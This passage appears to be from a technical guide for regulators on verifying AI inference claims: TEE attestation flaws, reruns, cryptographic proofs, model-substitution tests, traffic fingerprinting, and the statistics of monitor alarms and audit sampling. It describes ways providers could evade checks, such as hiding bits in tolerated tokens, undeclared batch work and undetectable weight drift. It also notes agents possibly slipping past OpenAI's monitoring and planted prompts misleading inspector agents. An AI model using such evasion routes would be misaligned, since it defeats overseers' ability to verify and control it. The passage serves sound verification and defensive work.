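Outside reviewers had come close to finding the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. In August, it found that SGLang's administrative controls required no password, and in September it found that only one other program kept outsiders from reaching them. It missed a flaw in that program and didn't notice how much damage an intruder could do through the controls. The reviewers could get this far only because NEAR AI had published its code and settings.

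Miller describes a similar failure at Venice. A researcher known as KTibow found a weakness in Venice's encryption that could let someone in control of its servers read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had covered the same code and missed it.

These reviews are mostly unpaid. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI and Phala both use. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in this software. A regulator who wants to rely on an attested monitor should therefore expect to pay for a professional audit, and for another when the provider changes the measured software.

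## Checking reported inference by running it again

An attested machine can still sign false results if its approved software has a flaw, as NEAR AI's did. A verifier who has the model's weights can also check the results by running the recorded inference again on trusted equipment and comparing the outputs. This would probably have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect, because the original model would have refused requests that the modified one answered. The comparison is harder because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when nobody has cheated.

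### Why an honest rerun can differ

Some of the variation is deliberate, because most services pick tokens partly at random. A random number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same numbers. The verifier can therefore remove this variation by reusing the provider's seed, but rounding is harder to deal with.

Because computers round as they add, the order of a sum can change its result. In the earlier example with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 came to either 1,000 or 1,010. A GPU splits a model's long sums into parts and computes them in parallel, and the split depends on the batch size, the software version and the type of GPU. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but one can change a token and therefore the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random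 sampling turned off and produced 80 different answers.

Mixture-of-experts models can also vary between runs because some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts. The experts that process one user's token can then depend on which other users' tokens are in the batch.

### Comparing tokens with a trusted reference

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far the provider's tokens are from those that a trusted copy of the model would have picked. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the trusted copy together and gets the scores for every position, without having to generate the answer again. This often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

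Many serving engines sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can recreate the noise. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ its noise and $T$ the temperature, the difference for a reported token $t$ is

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the totals are 5.25 for "Lyon", 5.20 for "Paris" and 2.25 for "Rome". The verifier expects "Lyon", so reporting that token gives a difference of zero. Reporting "Paris" gives a difference of 0.05, which rounding might explain, but reporting "Rome" gives a difference of 3, which is almost certainly too large to be caused by rounding.

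The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted hardware. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 output tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in four bits to save memory, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect). It also detected wrong seeds, wrong temperatures and simulated bugs.

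Detection is harder if the verifier has to allow for several kinds of hardware. When an honest provider might have used either of two types of GPU, the normal variation in one mixture-of-experts model partly hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The change was much easier to detect when the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU.

In a second version of DiFR, the provider sends a compressed copy of some activations with its answer, and the verifier compares them with activations it computes itself. This detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from just two output tokens. But a provider could write any text, run the correct model on it and submit the activations, which would match perfectly. A match therefore shows only that the model processed the text, which it may not have written. Checking the tokens against the seed also verifies the sampling step.

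Customers can already run the token check on open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the seed irrelevant. Providers also have reason to run it. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had stopped its service from picking the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

### Reproducing every bit

A dishonest provider can exploit any check that tolerates small differences. Suppose a check accepts either of two tokens at 2% of positions. The provider could send one hidden bit with each choice, or 2.5 gigabytes over a trillion tokens. It could also alter the serving software slightly, or add undeclared requests to a batch, and blame the differences on rounding.

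*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. The June paper tested vLLM and another common engine without special settings for reproducibility, and repeated runs gave identical numbers as long as the conditions stayed the same. The only unpredictable results came from certain programs for quantized models that use "atomic" addition, in which parallel threads add to a total in whatever order they finish.

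To reproduce the rest, the verifier needs to know:

1. the GPU model;
2. the exact weights, in the quantized form that ran;
3. how the provider divided the model among GPUs, for prefill and for decode;
4. the versions of all the relevant software, including any custom programs;
5. the batch size at every forward pass.

Only the last of these normally changes while the service runs, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the provider also has to record each request's phase and length. The contents of the other requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests, so the provider doesn't have to record them.

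The verifier doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya also wrote software that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. It copies each rounding step. For example, the A100's matrix units add eight products at a time, lining them up with the largest and cutting off the digits that don't fit. For functions such as exponentials, which the chip only approximates, Cankaya recorded the hardware's outputs in a lookup table.

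The emulator exactly reproduced the MLP blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Nvidia's A100, L40, L40S and H100. In an attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched. The emulator doesn't yet cover other makers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

Emulation is slow but probably affordable for spot checks. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone and at least ten times as many with emulation. The provider would need to store only a hash of the final layer's activation at the last token, not all the activations, since almost any change earlier in the computation would alter the hash.

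Rounding errors depend on the hardware and the batch size, so they can serve as evidence of both. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek's for its V4 models, gives the same result at every batch size. This makes reruns easier, but the outputs can no longer be used to tell whether the provider ran extra requests alongside the declared ones. A regulator who wants to detect undeclared work may therefore prefer software whose results vary with batch size.

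### Letting the provider prove its own rerun

All these methods require the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model will rarely hand over. In a system that Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose, the provider reruns selected requests itself and proves the result:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, much like a hash, that fixes the full-precision model it claims to serve.
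2. With each answer, it sends a commitment to the scores behind every choice of token and expert. Storing the data takes about a kilobyte per token at most.
3. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer.
4. The provider reruns the request at full precision, following the original choices, and proves how far the new scores are from the old ones.

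Following the original choices stops a single rounding difference from sending the rerun down a different path. The distance at each step is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one set of token probabilities into the other. If the original run gave two tokens 70% and 30% and the rerun gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.15. For a service that claims to run Llama 3 70B, large distances were rare unless something had changed:

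| What the provider ran | Steps with a distance above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model in bfloat16 | 0.017% |
| The claimed model in an 8-bit format | 1.7% |
| The much smaller Llama 3 8B | 11% |

Across four models, the audit caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of requests that ran in the 8-bit format, and at least 42% of those that went to a smaller model. A low rate per request can be enough against a provider that cheats routinely, because the auditor gets many chances to catch it. Guo and colleagues assume the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor. Their estimated false positive rate, below 1 in 100,000, is extrapolated from a few thousand honest requests.

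Recording the data reduced throughput by 1% or less. The reruns took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference because the prototype performed them on a processor inside an Intel TDX enclave. Using the enclave means the prototype still depends on Intel, although it doesn't need GPUs with secure hardware.

The same method should catch a provider that bills for hidden tokens the model never generated. Guo and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument, not a separate experiment. A provider that made the model generate useless reasoning would presumably still pass, because the model did perform the computation.

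### Why full cryptographic proofs are still expensive

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave. It shows that a committed model produced an output without revealing the weights, and it relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give four reasons why such proofs cost so much more than the inference they cover:

- Proofs use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic.
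- A proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this meant allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time.
- The prover has to encode and hash all those values, or process them in some other costly way.
- The data may not fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover loses time moving them in and out.

Proof times have fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving 4,096 tokens of the larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. At that rate, proving one request in a thousand would add 4% to 5% to the computation, but proving every request would require dozens of times the provider's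 current capacity.

Sable also requires the provider to serve an integer version of the model, because that is the version its proofs cover. That version's most likely token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, although integer versions of related models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

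Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. On one H100, it proves about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. But its default proof checks only one output token at the end of a 1,024-token window. It doesn't check random sampling or detect whether the provider cut an answer short.

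*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that reduces computation by proving less. The prover commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a sampled path. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on different computations producing distinguishable intermediate values.

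### Testing a service without the provider's help

A customer who gets no seeds, activations or proofs can still compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) recounts a 2024 study of Llama models in which the outputs of 11 of 31 commercial services differed statistically from those of the reference weights. Some of the 11 may have been honest providers using different settings. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the services have changed.

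Bruckner uses much shorter answers. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model has favourites, and these differ from model to model. The July 2026 study put ten such one-word tasks to 165 models in four languages, at a total cost of $34.44. It compares two sets of answers, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

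The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If the reference returns "7" 80% of the time and "3" otherwise, and the tested service returns "7" 40% of the time and "3" otherwise, the divergence is about 0.12.

With all the tasks, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. With about 120 one-word questions, the rate was 10.6%. These rates may be too low because the genuine comparisons used two halves of the same model's answers, while a real audit would usually compare two different providers.

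Bruckner compared providers that claimed to serve the same model, and 10 of 34 pairs differed by amounts otherwise seen between different models. One company's flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. These results are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove that a provider substituted one model for another, because a hidden system prompt or another setting could also change the answers, as Camargo's analysis showed.

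A provider may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tries to detect this while allowing for honest differences in settings. It runs each returned answer through the claimed model and compares the answer's surprisal, which is high when the model considers the tokens unlikely, with the amount the model would expect. If $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the answer's score is

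$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An answer scores 3.5 if its total surprisal is 185 and the expected total under the model is 150, with a standard deviation of 10. The settings an honest service might use tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails if, under every permitted configuration, this count is higher than in at least 95% of simulated audits of an honest service.

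In tests on 26 honest services in October 2026, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of GPU time. An adapted version of the 2024 study's test, which had to allow for the same range of honest settings, never detected 10% substitution in the trials with short answers.

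API-TAIL had no chance of detecting 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release served from its developer's platform with default settings. It also treats 8-bit weights as legitimate, so it can't show that a provider kept a promise to use 16-bit weights. And it needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most closed models. For those, a customer can use Bruckner's method if the developer runs a service that the customer trusts as a reference.

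### Who supplies the inputs to a rerun

The value of a rerun depends partly on where its inputs come from:

| Input | Usual source | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A public copy, or the provider for a closed model | The provider serves the wrong model and supplies that model for the rerun |
| Seed | The provider, the customer or both | A provider that chooses freely can try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers |
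| Software, hardware and batch sizes | The provider | A false entry will usually cause a mismatch, but so will an honest mistake |
| Prompts and answers | The provider's log, the customer or a network recorder | The provider leaves out requests |

The verifier can deal with the first problem by comparing the hash of the supplied weights with that of the approved model. Sable deals with the second by deriving the seed from a random number that the customer sends.

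The last problem is harder, because a provider could hand over accurate records of only half its traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording traffic independently. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash everything that passes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the provider would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and require the provider to take the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

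Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the provider a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the provider could confirm that only hashes leave. The device would also rewrite packet headers and adjust timing, because the provider could hide messages in either.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Streaming services often send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, so recording a trillion tokens would take about 200 terabytes for the wrappers alone. Someone would also have to guard the building to make sure no cable or radio link bypasses the devices. Because the devices record only what crosses the boundary, a provider could still run undeclared work and keep the results inside, or use an unmonitored data centre.

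*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system that accepts an imperfect match and measures how well an approved computation predicts each output. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for hidden results.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, describes how the secure facility might work, assuming that rival governments are checking each other. The provider, the verifier and a third party would each supply a computer, and the facility would release a result only if all three computers agreed. Each computer could send heavy calculations to a fast but untrusted machine without including the answer the provider had reported. The machine would then have to do the calculation, because it would have no answer to copy.

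A provider that couldn't produce data matching a recorded hash would fail the check immediately. If the data matched but the rerun gave a different output, the provider might have lied about its settings, run a different job or had a technical fault. Cankaya calls for an investigation in that case and suggests that both sides agree on the procedure beforehand.

### When the signed weights aren't the weights that run

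Developers increasingly sign the full-precision weights they release, but many people run a smaller, quantized file that someone else made from them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular quantized format. None of the 198 they could assess recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly from its source, partly because the format has no field for the software environment that produced the file.

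Liu and Tsai exactly recreated seven of eight files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, using a common type of processor. They first had to work out two missing settings, a compiler option that affects rounding and a setting for how far to compress each part of the model. They also needed the publisher's own calibration data, since recalculating it didn't give a match.

Signing the quantized file would show who published it, but not that it came from the signed weights. Liu and Tsai recommend that the publisher also sign a list of all the conversion's inputs and settings, so that others can repeat it and compare hashes. Even this wouldn't catch full-precision weights designed to misbehave only after quantization.

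When a provider serves a quantized model, a regulator who evaluated the full-precision version needs two checks. Rerunning inference with the quantized file can confirm that the provider served that file, and repeating the quantization can confirm that the file came from the evaluated weights. The regulator would still have to test the quantized model's behaviour, since quantization changes some of its answers.

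### What a matching rerun leaves to judge

Suppose a provider's log records a deception score of 0.91 for an answer, and a rerun with the same weights, text and probe also gives 0.91. The match is strong evidence that the reported computation produced the score. But if the probe mainly responds to negative language rather than deception, the rerun will reproduce that mistake.

Cankaya's draft separates the rerun from the decision about whether the work was allowed. Software can definitively check whether a model is approved by comparing its hash with a list, but deciding whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI agents to inspect the records, although a user could plant instructions in a prompt to mislead them. A rerun could show that the approved model wrote a particular email, word for word, but a person or another system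 would still have to recognise the email as a scam.

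## Judging the evidence as a whole

A rerun or a probe score usually reaches the verifier as part of a larger file, in which some of the evidence is strong, some is weak and some is missing. Suppose a provider tells a regulator on 1 December that its approved model served all its traffic in November with a harmful-request monitor running. The case and its numbers are invented. The regulator has six pieces of evidence:

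| Evidence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log of 1,000,000 requests, each with a monitor score | Provider, which sent the latest hash to the regulator every midnight | The hashes match |
| TEE receipts | The provider's attested machines | The machines loaded the approved weights, settings and monitor |
| Reruns of 300 log entries | Regulator, which picked the entries at random | All 300 match |
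| Change log | Provider | The monitor and the logger were off for six hours on 14 November during an upgrade |
| Count of requests | The cloud host that carries the provider's traffic | 1,040,000 requests, including 12,000 during the upgrade |
| Test of the monitor | Provider | On a benchmark, it flagged 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones |

The regulator should split the provider's statement into parts and grade each one:

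| Part of the claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The approved model answered the logged requests | Supported | The receipts and all 300 reruns agree |
| The approved model answered all requests | Unsupported | 40,000 requests have no log entry |
| The monitor ran all month | Contradicted | The provider's own change log shows a six-hour gap |
| The monitor catches harmful requests | Unsupported | Nobody has tested it on this provider's traffic |

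The provider didn't state the last part outright, but most readers would assume it from the words "harmful-request monitor".

A claim is "contradicted" if the regulator has evidence against it, and "unsupported" if the regulator merely lacks enough evidence for it. The upgrade explains 12,000 of the missing requests. The other 28,000 might be failed connections that the host counted twice, or real requests that never reached the logger. Until the provider accounts for them, the regulator can't conclude that the approved model answered them or that another model did.

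### What the monitor's alarms mean

Suppose the monitor, which might be a system like RouteScan, is as accurate on live traffic as on the benchmark, and that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. These rates are illustrative and don't describe any real service. The million logged requests then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The monitor raises 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 correct alarms and 0.10 × 999,000 = 99,900 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

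$$\frac{900}{900 + 99{,}900} \approx 0.9\%.$$

An alarm raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 112, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 9,000. But a regulator who treated every flagged user as a likely offender would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

The total number of alarms is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. The monitor in the example raises 100,800 alarms, and it would still raise 100,000 if none of the requests were harmful. A rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 10.08% would produce the same difference. A provider that reports fewer alarms than last month therefore hasn't shown that misuse fell.

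The regulator can estimate the share of alarms that are correct by having someone read a random sample of them. A sample of 1,000 alarms would include about nine harmful requests. Estimating how many harmful requests the monitor misses takes more work, because only 100 of the 899,200 unflagged requests are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would have about a one in ten chance of including any harmful ones.

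A regulator can test the monitor with fewer resources by sending known harmful requests through the live service. If the monitor flags 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for requests of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The result may not apply to kinds of requests that the regulator didn't think to send.

### What a second check adds

Now suppose a second detector with the same error rates reviews every alarm, and the provider acts only when both agree. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the second one keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones:

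| Arrangement | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Second check with independent errors | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| Second check with correlated false alarms | 810 | 59,940 | 1.3% |

The improvement comes at a cost, because the two detectors together miss 190 harmful requests, up from 100 for the monitor alone.

In the last row, the second detector still flags 10% of harmless requests overall, but it flags 60% of those the monitor wrongly flagged. This could happen if both respond to alarming words. Two probes that read the same activations, or that learned from the same labels, are likely to make the same mistakes. The regulator should therefore measure how often the second detector corrects the monitor's errors, which its accuracy on a separate benchmark doesn't show.

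The evidence about which model ran can also contain correlated errors. The regulator checks both the receipts and the weights used for the reruns against the approved model's hash in its register. If a clerk entered the wrong hash, both checks could pass the wrong model. The cloud host's count, which exposed the missing requests, is more independent because it comes from a different organisation using different equipment.

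In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar point about agreements between states. They argue that because every verification tool is imperfect, states will often have to combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Adding more tools with the same weakness would help much less.

### How much 300 matching reruns show

If a fraction $f$ of the log entries name the wrong model, and a check always catches a false entry, then $n$ random checks find at least one with probability

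$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the entries are false, a regulator who makes 300 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, but the chance falls to about 26% if 0.1% are false. In a log of a million requests, the regulator would therefore probably find at least one false entry if there were 10,000, but would probably find none if there were 1,000. It would take about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000.

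Checking 300 entries gives almost the same assurance for a log of a billion entries as for a log of a million, as long as the regulator picks the entries at random after the provider has handed over the hashes.

A targeted sample can be more efficient if the regulator has reason to suspect a particular period. Suppose all 10,000 false entries fall on one day with about 33,000 requests. Roughly 30% of that day's entries are then false, and ten random checks from that day would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

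Real checks miss some false entries. If a check catches a false entry with probability $s$, the formula becomes

$$1 - (1-sf)^n.$$

With $s = 80\%$ and 1% of entries false, 300 checks have a 91% chance of finding at least one false entry. With $s = 10\%$, the chance drops to 26%. The lower value is realistic for subtle changes, since the audit by Guo and colleagues caught at most 10.3% of requests that ran in an 8-bit format.

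Checks can also fail on honest entries because of rounding or a mistake in the recorded settings. If this happens 0.5% of the time, an honest provider would have at least one mismatch in 300 checks about 78% of the time, so the regulator can't treat a single mismatch as proof of misreporting. It could require five mismatches before rejecting the log, which would wrongly reject an honest provider only about 2% of the time. But if 1% of the entries were false, this rule would detect the problem only 47% of the time, even if the check caught every false entry it tested.

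A better approach is to investigate each mismatch. A measure such as DiFR's helps because it gives the size of the disagreement as well as a pass or fail. The regulator can also ask for the exact software and batch size, then use them to repeat the run. It should decide on these steps before seeing any results, so that neither side can argue afterwards for the rule that suits it.

### Requests that never reached the log

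The regulator drew all 300 entries from the log, so the reruns give no information about the 40,000 requests outside it. Checking all million entries wouldn't help either.

With the host's count, the regulator can at least work out a worst case. The reruns are consistent with up to about 1% of the logged entries being false, which is 10,000 requests. If another model also answered all 40,000 unlogged requests, the total would be 50,000 out of 1,040,000, or 4.8% of the traffic. Most of that uncertainty comes from the missing entries, so although another 2,700 reruns could cut the limit on false entries from 10,000 to about 1,000, the worst case would still be 3.9%. The regulator would learn more by asking about the 28,000 unexplained requests.

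Even the host's count covers only traffic that crosses the host's network, so it would leave out traffic at a second data centre or from staff who use the model on the provider's own machines. The phrase "all traffic" needs a definition that covers these cases, because a log could include all customer traffic and still leave out internal use.

Internal use can include some of a company's most sensitive work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that when METR began its review in July, OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. In October, OpenAI listed audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitoring.

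Measuring coverage without the provider's cooperation would require new equipment. Harack and colleagues think that states largely cannot verify each other's compliance with rules about computation in data centres today, but that they could within about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and use a jointly verified facility to check private data.

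### Why some changes stay undetectable

The approved model in this case is frozen, so a hash check would reveal any change to its weights. For a model that keeps learning, the verifier also has to test the outputs, and Nagaraj proved that small enough changes escape such tests.

Let $D(\Delta W)$ be the behavioural divergence between the original model and a copy whose weights differ by $\Delta W$, measured on a fixed set of test inputs. Because of noise, the test can detect a divergence only if it exceeds some threshold $\delta$. The undetectable changes are therefore

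$$U_\delta = \{\Delta W : D(\Delta W) \le \delta\}.$$

The theorem is that for any threshold $\delta > 0$, there is some distance $r > 0$ such that every weight change smaller than $r$, in any direction, is undetectable. If the weights don't change, the divergence is zero. The output probabilities vary continuously with the weights, meaning without sudden jumps, so the divergence does too. It therefore stays below $\delta$ when the change is small enough.

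A toy model with one weight, $w$, shows the effect. It answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 50% when $w = 0$. Moving the weight from 0 by a small amount $\epsilon$ produces a divergence of about $\epsilon^2/8$. With a threshold of 0.001, the weight can move by about 0.09 without detection, which changes the probability of "yes" to about 52%. A threshold 100 times lower would still miss weight changes of up to about 0.009.

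The theorem assumes that the test uses only the model's outputs on fixed inputs, that its threshold is above zero, and that the outputs vary continuously with the weights. It therefore doesn't limit a hash check, which reads the weights themselves.

Nagaraj doesn't calculate $r$ for any real model, or show how quickly it shrinks as the test improves or the provider supplies more telemetry. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so $r$ could in principle be smaller than the smallest change a computer can make to them.

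In a simulation with the 24-weight classifier described earlier, Nagaraj changed the weights in 20 random directions that had little effect on the training objective, and set the threshold at 0.001. The test missed all 20 changes at a distance of 0.01 and detected all 20 at 0.05. These figures apply only to that classifier.

The theorem also doesn't show that an undetected change could do any harm. A change smaller than $r$ barely affects the answers to the test inputs. It might affect answers to other inputs more, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

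Nagaraj also argues that telemetry limits hidden drift to $\epsilon^*$, the largest distance in $U_\delta$. But as defined, $\epsilon^*$ is infinite for Nagaraj's own classifier. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the weights can move any distance in certain directions without detection. These changes to the weights are harmless because the model behaves exactly as before, so a regulator should set its tolerance in terms of behaviour, not distance between weights.

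### Telemetry and direct audit

Nagaraj concludes that telemetry can narrow the scope of direct audits but can't replace them, and proposes combining continuous telemetry with periodic inspection of the weights inside a TEE. Nagaraj presents this as a design recommendation and doesn't claim to have proved it.

The suggested timing comes from a simple calculation. If hidden drift can move the weights by at most $\mu$ a day and the regulator tolerates a total of $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, the time between audits should be at most

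$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{tol}}}{\mu}.$$

With a drift of 0.002 a day and a tolerance of 0.06, the regulator would audit every 30 days. This is cautious because it assumes all the drift goes in one direction. But the regulator has to guess the drift rate $\mu$, since telemetry can't measure the speed of changes it fails to detect, so the schedule is less scientific than the formula makes it look.

The recommendation is sound, though the worked case supports it better than the theorem does. Forty thousand missing requests and a monitor that nobody has tested on live traffic are probably bigger problems than a tiny change in the weights. Inspecting the weights wouldn't solve either. An auditor would also need to examine the network settings and the serving code, test the monitor and talk to the staff who ran the upgrade.

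Telemetry makes such a visit more productive because the auditor can start with the six-hour gap and the 28,000 unexplained requests. It also covers the weeks between visits. How much the regulator can rely on telemetry depends partly on the provider. Ansari warns that calling today's mechanisms ready assumes that the deployer cooperates, so a regulator with reason to doubt a provider should audit it more often.

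Recent reviews at AI companies show some of what direct access adds. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe three weeks with access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitor settings, along with interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the AI agents' inference OpenAI monitored. Constantin reports their estimate that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic for OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The width of that range suggests that coverage can be hard to estimate precisely even from inside a company.

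Rein had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR (2026) described in March. Many of the systems Rein tested appear in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could compare the results with specific claims. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the report's major claims. This result is more useful to a regulator than a general verdict that the monitoring is good or bad.

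Audits go out of date, though. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's system as it stood on and before 21 July, and didn't evaluate changes already under way. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't checked this. By the grades in the worked case, OpenAI's claim is unsupported, although it may well be true.

Both reviews also depended on the company's agreement. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A regulator that must choose its own questions and dates may need legal powers of inspection.

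### Wording the finding

The regulator in the worked case hasn't carried out a direct audit, so it can't conclude that the provider's statement was true or that the service was safe. It could write:

The provider's log for November 2026 contains 1,000,000 requests. The regulator reran 300 randomly selected entries, and all of them matched the approved model. If a rerun always exposes a different model, this gives about 95% confidence that the approved model answered at least 99% of the logged requests. The cloud host counted another 40,000 requests that do not appear in the log. The regulator does not know which model answered them, so the evidence does not support the claim that the approved model served all traffic. The provider's change log shows that the monitor was off for six hours on 14 November, which contradicts the provider's claim that it ran throughout the month. The request log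 contains a monitor score for every request it lists, but the regulator has not established how many harmful requests the monitor caught or missed.
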